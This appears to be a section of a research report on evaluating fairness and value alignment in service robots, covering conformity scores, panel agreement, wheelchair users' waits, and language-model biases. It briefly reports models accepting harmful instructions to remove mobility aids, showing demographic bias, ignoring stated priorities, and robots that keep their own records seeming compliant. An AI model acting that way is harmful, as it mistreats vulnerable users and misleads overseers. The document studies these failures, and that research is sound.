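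Rule compliance is easy to check only when the rule is exact. To check whether the robot served people in order of arrival, the deployer needs a record of when each person asked. To check "most urgent first", it needs a record of how urgent each request was, and if the robot made that record, it will nearly always appear to have complied. The deployer should also count breaches of hard limits individually instead of averaging them, because a robot that takes 99 people to their destinations and abandons one blind visitor on a staircase has a compliance rate of 99 per cent.

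### One log, three verdicts

The following invented log covers 100 conflicts, each between two people, one of whom has to wait. The users' profiles imply who should wait in every case, and a panel of eleven judges voted on each conflict without knowing what the robot did.

| What the log shows | Result | Verdict it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that match the declared profiles | 95 of 100 | The software works as designed |
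| Decisions that match the panel's majority | 70 of 100 | Outsiders would often have chosen differently |
| Appearances in which a wheelchair user had to wait | 28 of 40 (70%) | The robot may be treating wheelchair users unfairly |
| Appearances in which anyone else had to wait | 72 of 160 (45%) | (comparison for the row above) |

The log contains neither fairness ratings nor a published rule, so the hospital can't calculate the other two measures from it.

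Agreement with the panel in 70 cases sounds better than it is, because some agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*kappa* = (*observed agreement* − *chance agreement*) ÷ (1 − *chance agreement*)

The robot and the panel each favoured the interrupting user in 50 of the 100 conflicts. If their choices were unrelated, they would both favour the interrupting user in about a quarter of the conflicts and both favour the active user in another quarter, so chance agreement is 0.5. Their observed agreement is 0.7, so kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.4, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

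The correction for chance matters more when one answer is common. Suppose the robot and the panel had each favoured the active user in 90 of the 100 conflicts. Chance agreement would be 0.82, so agreement in 84 conflicts would give a kappa of only 0.11. The hospital could truthfully advertise 84 per cent agreement with independent judges, even though the robot had switched users in only 2 of the 10 conflicts where the panel thought it should.

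In the original log, better programming wouldn't bring the robot much closer to the panel. If the engineers corrected the 5 decisions that didn't match the profiles, and the panel approved of every correction, the robot would match the profiles in every conflict but the panel in only 75. In the other 25, the panel disagrees with the choice that follows from the users' declared values, so somebody has to decide which standard should prevail.

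The score of 70 also doesn't show how divided the panel was, because a vote of six to five against the robot counts the same as a vote of eleven to none. If all 30 mismatches were six to five, nearly half the judges sided with the robot each time, and another panel could easily have reversed many of the results. A hospital could check this by having a second panel vote on the same conflicts. If the two panels agreed on only 72 conflicts, a robot that agreed with one of them on 70 would be doing about as well as anyone could expect.

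Some conflicts have no clear answer, and a preliminary survey can identify them. To choose pictures for their labelling task, Pusceddu and colleagues did something similar. They asked volunteers online to place 55 sets of pictures on a seven-point scale between two words, and analysed the answers of the 60 who passed an attention check. They kept 21 sets for which either the most common answer was one of the three middle points or more than half of the answers fell on those points. A hospital could put Alice at one end of such a scale and Bob at the other, then score the robot separately on clear and open cases, because disagreeing with the panel about a clear case would be a much more serious failure.

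### What would make the gap unfair?

The deferral rates of 70 and 45 per cent don't show how wheelchair users fared against other people. When two people without wheelchairs compete, one has to wait no matter how the robot treats wheelchair users, so these cases pull the rate for people without wheelchairs towards 50 per cent.

If all 40 appearances by wheelchair users were in conflicts with people who didn't use wheelchairs, the wheelchair users lost 28 of these conflicts and the others lost only 12, or 30 per cent. But if ten conflicts were between two wheelchair users, those conflicts would account for 20 of the appearances and 10 of the deferrals. Wheelchair users would then have lost 18 of the 20 mixed conflicts, or 90 per cent. The hospital can't tell these cases apart unless the log records who competed with whom.

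If the 40 mixed conflicts were separate, chance is an unlikely explanation, because a robot that tossed a coin would produce a split at least this uneven, in either direction, in about one log in 60. But the 40 conflicts may not involve 40 different wheelchair users. If a man who comes in every day for physiotherapy accounts for 25 of them, the log is good evidence of how the robot treats him but weak evidence of how it treats wheelchair users in general.

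Another possible explanation is that wheelchair users tend to reach the robot second, perhaps because they have to wait for lifts. A robot that rarely left its active user would then keep them waiting more often. In this log, timing alone can't explain the gap, since the robot favoured the interrupting user in exactly half of the conflicts.

Differences in need might explain it. Suppose that in 20 of the 40 conflicts, the other person had a medical emergency or an appointment about to start, and in the other 20, the two people's needs were about equal. The 28 deferrals could divide in either of these ways.

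| | Other person's need was greater (20 conflicts) | Needs were about equal (20 conflicts) |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility A | Wheelchair user waited in 18 | Wheelchair user waited in 10 |
| Possibility B | Wheelchair user waited in 12 | Wheelchair user waited in 16 |

Under A, the gap disappears when needs are equal. Under B, wheelchair users waited in 80 per cent of the conflicts in which the other person had no greater need, and the hospital would have to justify that. Even the result under A depends on an accurate record of need. If wheelchair users tell the app less about their health than other people do, they had the greater need in some of the conflicts that look equal.

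The hospital should also check whether the profiles caused the gap. Even if all 5 decisions that didn't match the profiles wrongly made a wheelchair user wait, following the profiles would still have made wheelchair users wait in 23 of their 40 appearances. So at least 23 of the 28 deferrals result from what users declared, or from the list of dispositions that designers gave them to rank. The hospital can't answer a complaint about those deferrals by citing the software's high conformity score.

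The two rates also shouldn't necessarily be equal. Ethics experts consulted by Abbo and colleagues preferred equity to treating everyone the same. Equity here means treating people differently according to their circumstances so that they end up equally well off. A wheelchair user who can't open the heavy doors without the robot may have a claim to wait less often than other people, though perhaps not if they are comfortable and in no hurry. The length of the waits matters too, since 28 waits of one minute could do less harm than 12 waits of 20 minutes.

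### Before and after the wait

Profile conformity is a good measure only if people would still give the same ranks after the robot had acted on them. Reichert and colleagues suggest that user studies could reveal mismatches between stated preferences and experiences. For example, Bob may give parents with small children a 5 when he is at home, but feel differently after standing outside the pharmacy for ten minutes.

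People can change their minds even without a robot. In Abbo and Belpaeme's *Users' Perspectives on Value Awareness in Social Robots* (2023), 17 volunteers from northern Italy, aged 15 to 29, designed home robots meant to understand human values. They then spent about five minutes thinking about matters such as privacy, trust and physical safety, and many groups changed their designs. One group had wanted a completely quiet and discreet robot, but decided it should make bystanders aware of its presence.

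Answers also depend on the setting people imagine. For nine of the twelve designs, the volunteers wanted the robot to obey an owner or administrator when orders conflicted. This would work in many homes, but neither Alice nor Bob owns the guide robot. Another suggestion would be easier to use in public. If one person told the robot to clear the table and another told it not to, the robot would ask why and learn that the second person wanted another glass of water.

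A study could reveal the mismatch in three stages. First, participants would fill in their profiles and say how fair they would find several deferrals described to them. Next, they would spend an afternoon sharing a robot in a real building, with errands that mattered to them a little, such as collecting a voucher before a desk closed. Afterwards, they would rate the fairness of the real deferrals and fill in their profiles again without seeing their earlier ranks.

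Some participants should never have to wait. People often give slightly different answers the second time for no particular reason, and researchers can use this group to measure that effect. Half of those who do wait should lose the robot because their own profile supports giving way, and half because of order of arrival. If only the people who waited because of their profiles later change their ranks, they have probably discovered that they don't like what they asked for. If both halves change their ranks equally, the waiting itself is a more likely cause.

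The researchers should look for changes in a user's ranks that would alter a decision. With Bob's original ranks, Alice scores 8 and he scores 4. Suppose that after his wait he lowers small children from 5 to 3 and raises elderly people from 4 to 5. Alice still scores higher, by 6 to 5, so the robot would make him wait again. If he also lowers urgency from 3 to 2, they tie at 5, and his ranks no longer support giving way to her. Recalculating a whole log this way might reduce a robot's conformity from 95 per cent under the original profiles to 80 per cent under the revised ones.

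Bob's later answer isn't necessarily better. He knows more about waiting, but he also has a fresh grievance, so the researchers should ask him again a week later. They should also question the people who went first. If someone who was served ahead of an old man later ranks elderly people higher, that looks like learning, but if people rank only their own group higher, and only after waiting, it looks more like self-interest.

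### Finding and grading values

If the designers left a consideration off the list, it will be missing from both the original and the revised profile. The HRI (human-robot interaction) Value Compass, a web tool by Abbo and colleagues, could help designers notice such omissions. The researchers drew up a list of values from published work, and six experts in the ethics and philosophy of technology helped them revise it. The final version has 26 topics under eight values: agency, connectedness, privacy, autonomy, equity, dignity, virtue and welfare. Designers first answer questions about who will use the robot, where and why. They then consider questions on each topic and receive an overview of their answers.

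The tool might help a team that had thought only about Alice and Bob to consider other people. The consent topic covers bystanders' privacy, which would bring in the woman on the bench. The exclusion topic covers robots that don't suit some people's habits or economic background, which would bring in shoppers without the app. But the tool doesn't score the choice of Alice over Bob or settle which value should prevail when two conflict.

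Abbo and colleagues recruited 46 people for a pilot study of the tool, and 20 finished the test, which covered two scenarios and took 70 minutes on average. Those 20 gave the tool a usability score of 68.38 out of 100, about average for digital tools. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement was 4.05 that the tool had helped them find values they would otherwise have missed, but only 2.90 that they would use it in their own studies. Nobody analysed the scenarios without the tool for comparison, so the 4.05 is only a measure of participants' impressions. The people who dropped out may also have liked the tool less.

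According to *From labs to living rooms*, participants interacted with iCub, a humanoid robot, in 30 scenarios where its actions violated privacy, freedom or social norms to varying degrees. They were most likely to accept violations of freedom and least likely to accept violations of norms. They also took longer to respond to more severe violations, which the researchers interpret as a sign of greater mental effort.

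The study's main conclusion is that people tend to put social norms above other principles. That conclusion depends on how well the scenarios were matched for severity. If the breaches of norms were generally more outrageous than the limits on freedom, people would reject them more often even if they cared equally about both values. Comparing milder and more severe violations of the same value avoids this problem. For example, researchers could keep Alice's and Bob's needs the same and lengthen Bob's wait from one minute to twenty to find when most people stop accepting it. A deployer could use that figure to set a limit on waiting.

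A revised version, *Evaluating human perception of value-laden decisions made by a humanoid robot*, says the main aim is to develop an implicit way to assess how important these values are at home. Implicit measures can detect reactions that people don't report. In Pusceddu and colleagues' experiment, for instance, participants looked more at the robot that talked about values, although their choices showed no clear preference for it. But a long look or a slow answer doesn't show whether someone approves. iCub also only described the scenarios, so participants didn't have to live with the consequences.

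### Eleven judges and a public poll

Judges can evaluate a robot's rules as well as its decisions. A competition at the RO-MAN robotics conference in August 2021 asked teams to design an ethical robot that fetched objects in a virtual home. Robohub's *RO-MAN Roboethics Competition* (2021) describes a household of a single mother who was a police officer, her teenage daughter, the daughter's boyfriend, a baby and a dog. The home also contained alcohol and the mother's handgun. Seven teams took part, and eleven judges evaluated the only complete entry.

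The entry, Jeeves, had three principles: prevent harm, respect privacy, and do only what the mother would accept doing herself. The team turned these into five rules. Jeeves wouldn't bring the boyfriend alcohol unless the mother asked for it, and it wouldn't give the baby chocolate while the dog was in the room, because chocolate is bad for dogs.

Measuring whether Jeeves followed these rules would be easy, but the judges' main doubts were about the rules themselves. Robohub's *Should a home robot follow what the mom says?* (2021) reports that they generally found the design understandable and simple to implement, but asked what would happen if a second adult lived there, or if the mother was drunk and made a bad decision. One judge imagined the daughter needing the gun to defend herself against an armed thief who had broken in, a case where Jeeves could refuse to bring it to her and still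 get a perfect compliance score.

The organisers also polled 172 members of the public, mostly from the United States. About 43 per cent thought the design dealt effectively with the ethical challenges, and about 40 per cent were undecided. About 60 per cent disliked its assumption that the mother's intentions and choices were always good. More people seemed to value privacy than physical safety, although the team had made preventing harm its first priority.

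This difference may reflect beliefs about risk rather than values. The organisers suggest that the public may not believe a home robot can really hurt anyone. Someone who thinks injuries are nearly impossible and someone who doesn't care about them could both put privacy first, so asking only about priorities wouldn't distinguish them. Asking respondents how likely they thought an injury was would help. A panel judging a guide robot could have the same problem, because its members may underestimate how painful it is for Bob to stand.

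Robohub reports the judges' comments but not their votes, so readers cannot calculate how far the judges agreed with each other or with the public. The organisers had planned a Citizen's Award for the design with the most public votes, but they received only one complete entry, so voters had nothing to compare. The next competition, in 2022, received five submissions, according to Open Roboethics Institute's *Second Roboethics Competition* (2022).

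### Matching one person's values

Another way to study alignment is to match a robot's values to its user's and see what changes. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat and Shi, 2023) did this with a computer game in which a student searched 40 sites for armed attackers. At each site, a software adviser recommended either going in at once or calling an armoured robot. Calling the robot took about 15 seconds, and a student who met an attacker without it lost health in the game. The student could ignore the advice.

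Some people care more about health and others about time. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated the same task with a weight *w* on health and 1 − *w* on time. An injury and a call for the armoured robot each cost 10 points before weighting, so if the probability of an attacker is *p*, the expected costs are:

- going in at once: 10 × *w* × *p*
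- using the armoured robot: 10 × (1 − *w*)

The armoured robot is the better choice when *p* is greater than (1 − *w*) ÷ *w*. Someone with a *w* of 0.8 should want it when the risk is above 25 per cent, and someone with a *w* of 0.6 only when the risk is above 67 per cent. The adviser can therefore estimate *w* from people's choices. If a player calls the armoured robot at a risk of 30 per cent, the adviser raises its estimate of how much that player cares about health.

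Bhat and Shi compared an adviser that adopted the player's estimated weights with two that kept their own. When the advisers began without a good estimate of people's values, the 24 players' trust averaged 0.65 out of 1 for the adaptive adviser and 0.42 and 0.45 for the others. The players also followed the adaptive adviser's recommendations at about 36 of the 40 sites, compared with 28 or 29 for the others. Their performance in the game didn't differ significantly between advisers.

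In an experiment with 30 other students, the advisers started with an estimate based on earlier players from the same population. Participants trusted all three advisers almost equally (0.71 to 0.73), and they intended to rely less on the adaptive adviser than on the one that learned nothing. Adapting to the individual seems to help only when the robot starts with a poor estimate.

Trust is also a poor measure of agreement. In the simulation, an adviser whose values didn't match the person's could still earn high trust when the risk was low. But trust was generally low when the person and the adviser were both extremely cautious, even though their values matched. The adviser considered the expected risk, while the person judged its advice by what happened, so its caution looked excessive whenever there was no attacker.

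Most of this doesn't apply to Alice and Bob. If two players with weights of 0.8 and 0.6 shared one adviser, they would want different advice whenever the risk was between 25 and 67 per cent. An adviser that averaged their weights would recommend the armoured robot when the risk was above 43 per cent, so each player would sometimes get advice against their values. Adapting to one player might raise that person's trust and lower the other's, which an experiment with one person per robot can't detect.

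The students could also reject bad advice, whereas Bob can't overrule a robot that has decided to leave him. The adviser could learn from dozens of choices, but a guide robot may see only one request from each person. A good starting estimate will also be harder to find. Bhat and Shi drew all their participants from one university, and they acknowledge that an accurate estimate would be harder to get in a more diverse population. A default profile that suited most hospital visitors could get good average ratings and still be wrong for wheelchair users.

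Even perfectly matched values might not guarantee alignment. According to *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023), they did in this task because the person and the adviser chose between the same two actions. Alice and the guide robot have different actions available, since she can walk or wait and it can lead her or leave. For people and robots with separate tasks, the paper mentions a "driver's test" for alignment by Brown, Schneider and Niekum. Such a test for a guide robot would have to include conflicts between users, and somebody would have to decide the correct answers.

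A few well-chosen sentences can also raise a robot's ratings, as they did for the value-aware robot in Pusceddu and colleagues' 2025 experiment. Each session had only one human, so that robot never had to choose between users.

### Whose agreement counts?

Whoever chooses the judges strongly influences the score. The studies described here used judges who were fairly easy to reach, such as online workers, university students and experts who accepted an invitation. A hospital that chose its own panel might pick staff, who see how much time the robot saves but rarely have to wait for it. It would be better for an outside body to draw names from patients, visitors and staff, and to include enough wheelchair users that their votes can be reported separately.

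A majority vote can hide the problem that the panel is supposed to find. If two of the eleven judges use wheelchairs and the other nine disagree with them, the two will lose every vote. The panel might then approve of all 28 deferrals in the invented log, in which case changing the robot to treat wheelchair users better would lower its kappa.

A simple check is to show the panel some conflicts twice, some time apart, changing only which person uses the wheelchair. If the verdict changes, the judges should have to explain why the wheelchair matters. They may have a good reason, such as a broken lift. If they don't, the hospital shouldn't use their verdict as a standard for the robot.

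Majority opinion is a reasonable guide when little is at stake, such as when two people in no hurry want the robot and the public largely agrees on whose turn it is. It should count for less in deciding whether a minority can use the building on fair terms. Gabriel points out that people's beliefs may be wrong, which applies to panels as well as to users. The panel's votes would still be useful evidence, because a deployer that departs from them should be able to explain why.

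Combining the measures into one number means deciding how much each counts, and a good result on one can cancel out a bad result on another. Suppose a hospital manager averages profile conformity, agreement with the panel, and 100 minus the gap in deferral rates. The invented log scores (95 + 70 + 75) ÷ 3 = 80. After a software update, a new log of 100 conflicts shows 99 per cent conformity and 80 per cent agreement with the panel. Wheelchair users now wait in 32 of 40 appearances and other people in 68 of 160, so the gap has grown from 25 points to 37.5. The combined score still rises, to (99 + 80 + 62.5) ÷ 3 = 80.5, and the manager could report this as an improvement.

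## Which values do robots run by language models favour?

A hospital that tells its robot to serve people in order of arrival can check each decision against that rule. If a language model makes the choice instead, there may be no written rule to check against, and the robot may still repeatedly put some kinds of people first. The evidence comes from tests of models on written or computer-generated scenes, and hardly any of it involves a working robot.

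### How a priority arises without a rule

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, describe how a method called SayCan uses such predictions to control a robot. Designers list the actions the robot can carry out, with a short description of each. The model calculates how likely each description is as a continuation of a text about the situation. The robot then picks the action with the highest score:

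*score* = *probability of the description, given the situation* × *probability that the robot can do it*

A vision-language model also takes in pictures, so it can base its choice on what the robot's camera sees.

Suppose the text says that a parent with a small child and an elderly man both want a guide, and ends with "First, I will help the". The model gives "parent" a probability of 0.52 and "man" 0.48. If the robot can guide both equally well and always picks the higher-scoring option, it will help the parent first every time it is given this text, even though the probabilities differ by only four percentage points.

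The second part of the formula can also create a priority. If heavy doors cut the robot's chance of successfully guiding a wheelchair user to 0.7, compared with 0.9 for other people, a model with no lean will still put the wheelchair user last.

A model may favour whichever person the text mentions first, so Azeem and colleagues ran each of their two-person prompts in both orders and averaged the results. A robot in use would probably run its prompt only once, so the order could affect its choice. Ng warns that the priorities of such robots vary across prompts, contexts and groups in ways that are hard to anticipate, so an engineer who makes a small edit to a prompt could change which user the robot makes wait.

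### Ten thousand household dilemmas

*ROBOTVALUES* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tests which values language models favour when they run robots in the home. In one example, an older woman is struggling to reach the bathroom while her husband is out in the yard. The robot could offer to help her, stay nearby and let her manage on her own, or call her husband. The June version of the test has 10,073 scenes, each with a picture from the robot's viewpoint, a short description and about seven possible actions.

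Language models wrote nearly all of this material. For each scene, the researchers took one World Values Survey respondent's details, such as country, age and household size, and added a room and a time of day. A model turned these into a situation and listed the people with a stake in it. It then proposed 17 actions, each meant to put a different value first. The values came from Abbo and colleagues' Value Compass and a list of ten norms for household robots.

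To label each action, a model wrote how each person in the scene might react to it, and a model then inferred from those reactions which value the action put first. The labels are very specific, such as "gentle deference to support elderly independence", so another model sorted them into the ten norms. A label of "privacy" records a model's prediction of what people in that home would care about, rather than any real person's reaction.

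The researchers started with 16,000 scenarios and used a model to reject poor material at each stage. They checked this filter against their own judgements on about 100 samples per stage, using F1, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect. Averaged over the separate criteria, the filter scored 0.88 for scenarios and at least 0.96 for actions, labels and images. But a scenario had to meet every criterion to be kept, and the filter scored only 0.68 on that overall decision. Its overall score for images was 0.79. The researchers later checked the images by hand and removed another 1,366 scenes, which left 8,707.

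The test covered ten vision-language models used in robotics. Most are small, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and the test left out general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Each model chose an action for every scene five times, with the actions listed in a different order each time.

A norm's score shows how strongly a model favours it over the others. The odds of a model choosing one norm over another are *e* to the power of the difference between their scores. For Qwen3-VL-2B, safety scores 0.70 and privacy −0.83, a difference of 1.53. The odds are about 4.6 to 1, so the model would choose safety over privacy about 82 per cent of the time.

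In the table, "security" means safeguarding sensitive information and "accommodation" means fitting in with people's routines. The last two columns show how often a model followed an instruction to put a norm first, split by whether the instruction matched its default choice.

| Model | Highest scores | Lowest scores | Followed a matching instruction | Followed a conflicting instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
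| Qwen3-VL-2B | Safety 0.70, accommodation 0.37 | Security −0.84, privacy −0.83 | 45.5% | 11.2% |
| Cosmos-Reason2-2B | Safety 0.63, accommodation 0.33 | Security −0.83, privacy −0.68 | 46.0% | 6.9% |
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B | Consideration 0.45, safety 0.43 | Security −0.77, privacy −0.45 | 51.3% | 10.3% |
| Molmo2-8B | Safety 0.53, accommodation 0.43 | Privacy −0.94, security −0.84 | 48.4% | 12.5% |
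| Molmo2-ER | Honesty 0.56, safety 0.38 | Privacy −0.68, security −0.67 | 47.9% | 12.2% |
| RoboBrain2.0-7B | Safety 0.55, efficiency 0.48 | Privacy −0.74, security −0.64 | 42.0% | 11.9% |
| InternVL3-2B | Safety 0.53, honesty 0.38 | Privacy −0.78, security −0.48 | 40.2% | 8.5% |
| InternVL3-8B | Safety 0.61, accommodation 0.39 | Security −0.95, privacy −0.91 | 47.9% | 16.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Safety 0.62, consideration 0.52 | Security −0.76, privacy −0.51 | 48.0% | 12.6% |
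| RLDX-1-VLM | Consideration 0.55, safety 0.48 | Security −0.83, privacy −0.63 | 46.3% | 13.4% |

Safety is among the top two norms for all ten models, and privacy and security are always the bottom two. Most deployers would welcome the high ranking of safety, but the low ranking of privacy is a concern for a guide robot that must not tell Bob about Alice's circumstances. A model that neglects privacy might explain Bob's wait by mentioning Alice's child.

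The pattern was broadly the same when the researchers removed the picture, the description or both. Even with only the list of actions, the models favoured safety and neglected privacy, so they seem to prefer certain kinds of action regardless of the scene. The low scores for security are based on less data than the other scores, though, because only 1.4 per cent of the actions in the later version carry that label, compared with 27 per cent for safety.

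### Telling the model to put another value first

When an instruction conflicted with a model's default, the model followed it between 7 and 17 per cent of the time. This was partly because the models' answers didn't always match the labels. When shown one action and asked which norm it put first, they gave the labelled answer in 35 to 50 per cent of the conflicting cases. But they gave that answer far more often than they followed the instruction, so they must often have identified the right kind of action and still chosen another.

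The scoring also counted a model as wrong unless a majority of its five answers agreed, which may help to explain why models followed even the matching instructions only about half the time. In the later version, the figures for conflicting instructions are somewhat higher, at 13.4 to 24.6 per cent, while a random choice would be right about 20 per cent of the time. A model that always stuck to its default would score close to zero, so the instructions had some effect, but not enough to be reliable.

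More specific instructions worked a little better. When the original detailed labels replaced the ten norms, models followed between 15.9 and 31.2 per cent of conflicting instructions. After Han and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-2B on some of the scenes, it also followed instructions better on scenes it hadn't seen. They then showed it a picture from a real robot arm's camera, in which a person was asleep near a table that needed cleaning. When told to put privacy first, the model left the table alone. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one picture.

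The details depend on the version of the test. An abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, also titled *RobotValues*, describes scenes with two actions instead of about seven. It lists compliance and conformity among the values that models favour less, and reports that models "sometimes" fail to override their defaults. All the versions report that models have default preferences that an instruction doesn't reliably override.

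This is a problem for Ng's proposal that station staff choose a prioritisation rule for each shift. If the rule is only a sentence in the model's prompt, the robot may say it is serving people in order of arrival while still favouring the same people as before. It would be safer to have ordinary software keep the queue and use the language model only to talk to people.

### From the household to the queue

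Household scenes can reasonably test whether a model will follow a stated priority, and a model that ignores one at home will probably ignore one in a station. But they can't show how it would treat two strangers who want the same thing. Two of the ten norms, following the owner's commands and maximising the owner's interests, assume that the robot has an owner. None of the ten concerns taking turns or treating people equally, although obeying social rules might cover queuing. Equity was among the 17 values used to write the actions, but it isn't scored separately. A model that made every wheelchair user wait could therefore get the same scores as one that didn't, as long as both chose the same kinds of action.

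The forced choice is another limitation, because the model has to pick from the list without finding out more first. A robot in a concourse can ask the tourist when the train leaves, and the answer may settle the matter without any ranking of values.

### Whom does the model help first?

Azeem and colleagues tested cases closer to the queue by varying the description of the person. Some of their prompts concerned one person and asked a model to set, for example, a level of trust, a rescue priority, a security risk or how far away the robot should stand. Seven other prompts asked it to choose between two people. The descriptions covered gender, ethnicity, nationality, religion, disability and age. The two models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, are now several generations old, so the results show what can go wrong but are weak evidence about current models. The work later appeared in a journal in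 2025, with Hundt as first author.

GPT-3.5 assigned low trust to people described as blind, mute or paralysed, and would have shown them a sad face. Mistral rated Palestinian, Muslim and Middle Eastern people as high security risks. GPT-3.5 predicted that a "Gypsy" person's room would be dirty but not a "Romani" person's, although the two words refer to the same group.

In two of the tasks, the robot chose whom to help. In one, it saw two guests in a hotel lobby and decided whose luggage to carry. In the other, it decided which of two museum visitors to approach first. The table gives the average difference in probability between the groups. A positive number means the model favoured the group named first, and 1 would mean it always did so with complete confidence.

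| Groups compared | GPT-3.5, hotel | GPT-3.5, museum | Mistral 7B, hotel | Mistral 7B, museum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | −0.43 | −0.25 | −0.14 | −0.01 |
| Cisgender people and trans, non-binary or agender people | 0.78 | 0.04 | −0.28 | −0.18 |
| White people and other ethnicities | 0.07 | −0.21 | −0.17 | −0.22 |
| British, American or Australian people and other nationalities | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
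| Christians and others | −0.18 | 0.03 | −0.32 | −0.27 |
| Non-disabled and disabled people | −0.97 | −0.37 | −0.28 | 0.24 |
| "An adult" and other ages | 1.00 | −0.24 | 0.29 | 0.05 |

In the hotel, GPT-3.5 nearly always helped the disabled guest first. Its average of −0.97 means it did so for almost every disability on a list that included deafness. Deafness doesn't make a suitcase harder to carry, so this preference is less sensible than it might look as a priority for vulnerable people. GPT-3.5 also put "an adult" ahead of every other age group. Its average of 1.00 means it made no exceptions, so it must have chosen the adult over "an elderly person" too, and Bob would have had to wait.

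Averages can also hide opposite results. GPT-3.5 put a White guest ahead of one described as African American but behind one described as Black, although the 0.07 average for ethnicity suggests even treatment. If camera software supplied the descriptions, a guest's place could depend on which of the two terms it used.

### A second person gives the robot an order

A robot that is interrupted has options other than choosing between two people. *COMMET* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for household robots that recognises four kinds of conflict: the object the robot needs is missing, the object is in the wrong state, somebody is in the way, or another person tries to command the robot or talk to it. In the last case, the robot can ignore the person and carry on, pause and talk, switch to the new user or task, or inform the original user and wait for instructions.

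Before the system runs, its user says how the robot should respond to each of 20 conflicts, five of each kind, and rates how urgent it is on a three-level scale. When a new conflict arises, the language model GPT-4o reads the user's five answers about that kind of conflict, summarises what the user seems to prefer and picks one of the four options.

The model predicts the preference of the person who set the task. If Bob interrupted while the robot was working for Alice, the model would use Alice's answers about earlier interruptions, and Bob's need would count only as far as the model predicted she would care about it. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a robot has to put an apple in the sink, but someone is washing their hands there. If the user is in a hurry, the best option in the example is to tell the person to leave.

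Alice's ranks also strongly influence the outcome of self-negotiation, but there she at least has to say how much a stranger's age or illness should count. It may be right for a robot in a home to side with whoever gave it the task, but in a station that person may only have arrived a minute earlier. Even a perfect prediction of what Alice wants would not settle whether Bob should wait.

Li and colleagues report how well the system detected conflicts, but not how often the predictions were right. They tested detection on pictures and speech collected by people who acted out the robot's point of view. The best version was right in 95 per cent of normal situations and 77 per cent of conflicts, compared with 92 and 50 per cent for GPT-4o alone. For a user who interrupts, errors in the other 23 per cent of conflicts could be the most serious failure, because a robot that mistakes Bob's request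 for background chatter doesn't weigh it against Alice's at all.

Switching too readily is risky as well. Azeem and colleagues found that language models accepted harmful instructions, including instructions to take away people's mobility aids. A robot that obeys whoever speaks last therefore needs fixed limits on what it will do.

### Changing one thing about the person

Researchers can test whether a robot treats people differently because of who they are by giving it two requests that differ only in the person's age, disability, language or accent. No such test of a public service robot seems to have appeared in 2026, though a short search could easily have missed one on accent or language.

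Some recent work comes close to testing whether robots would favour users from particular groups. *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (2026) gives language models three similar scenarios with different people in them and asks which person to prioritise. But its prompts tell the models to consider age, race and gender, which encourages the differences in treatment that a robot test would look for. In *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (2026), changing a demographic label shifted success rates by up to 14 per cent on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, but the label described the software agent rather than the person asking for help. *EmergencyBias* (2026) compares how often image generators depict people from different groups giving help in an emergency, so it concerns the helpers rather than the people who need help. *Designing Social Robots for Inclusive Child Wellbeing Assessment*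 (2026) recommends testing any language model in a social robot for bias by disability, age, nationality and religion, before and during deployment.

A test for a guide robot could use 200 scenes in which two people want to go the same distance and neither is in a hurry. The robot would face each scene twice, with one person using a wheelchair the first time and the other using one the second time. Their words, their positions and the order in which they ask would stay the same. If the robot serves the same person both times, the wheelchair made no difference to its choice.

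Suppose that happens in 150 scenes. In the other 50, the wheelchair user waits both times in 36 and goes first both times in 14. If the wheelchair had no consistent effect, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur in about one in 400 tests. If the robot was supposed to serve people in order of arrival, it broke that rule in all 50 scenes, including the 14 in which it favoured the wheelchair user.

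A second set of scenes should make the wheelchair relevant, for example by putting a flight of stairs on the shortest route. A good robot would ignore the wheelchair in the first set and might consider it in the second. A robot that behaved as GPT-3.5 did in the hotel would put the wheelchair user first in both. Researchers should also test combinations of characteristics, because they can't always predict the effect of two together from the effect of each alone. For example, GPT-3.5 expected a dirty room from a White man with ADHD but not from a Black man with ADHD.

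Written descriptions can't test the effect of accent or whether the robot notices both people. Azeem and colleagues cite audits in which the person detectors used in social robots were more likely to miss children, women and people with darker skin. The test should use real cameras and microphones, with speakers of different accents recording the same sentence, and should log whether the robot detected each person, what words it transcribed and whom it chose. If it transcribes "pharmacy" from one speaker and "far messy" from another, the second speaker may lose their turn before the language model compares the two people.

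## How should a deployed robot be tested, challenged and held to account?

Users need someone to tell when they think a robot has made a mistake, because tests will not catch every mistake before the robot goes into service, and people will go on disagreeing about which choices are mistakes. This applies to a traveller who lost her turn because the robot heard "pharmacy" as "far messy", and also to Bob, if he thinks the robot heard him correctly but chose badly.

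A fair procedure can partly replace agreement on values. Bob may never accept that parents should go first, but he may put up with waiting if he knows the rule, can object and gets a proper answer. Procedural legitimacy means that people accept a decision because of how it was reached, whatever its outcome. It depends heavily on contestability, a usable way for an affected person to challenge a decision and have it reviewed.

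### A menu, an announcement and a way to object

In Ng's design for the station concourse, the deployer sets a menu of priority rules, or "modes", staff choose one, and users can challenge individual decisions. The menu excludes discriminatory modes, and the design limits how often staff can switch. Users can't change the mode, because Ng expects that letting them do so would invite coercion and arguments under time pressure.

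In Ng's example, staff choose "urgency-first" at the start of the shift from a menu that also includes queue order and a mode that takes account of vulnerability. The robot later helps the distressed person who has lost a wallet before the tourist. It tells the tourist, "Priority mode: urgent needs first", and says it will come back to them next.

The tourist can object by voice, with a button or through an operator. The robot then briefly explains its decision and may pass the matter to staff. If the tourist tries to switch it to queue order, it replies that only station staff can do that. The system records the mode, the deferral, the challenge and what staff did about it.

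A challenge can help even when the robot has followed its rule correctly, because the user can tell the robot something it didn't know. For example, a tourist can say that their train leaves in four minutes, and an attendant can then give them directions while the robot deals with the wallet.

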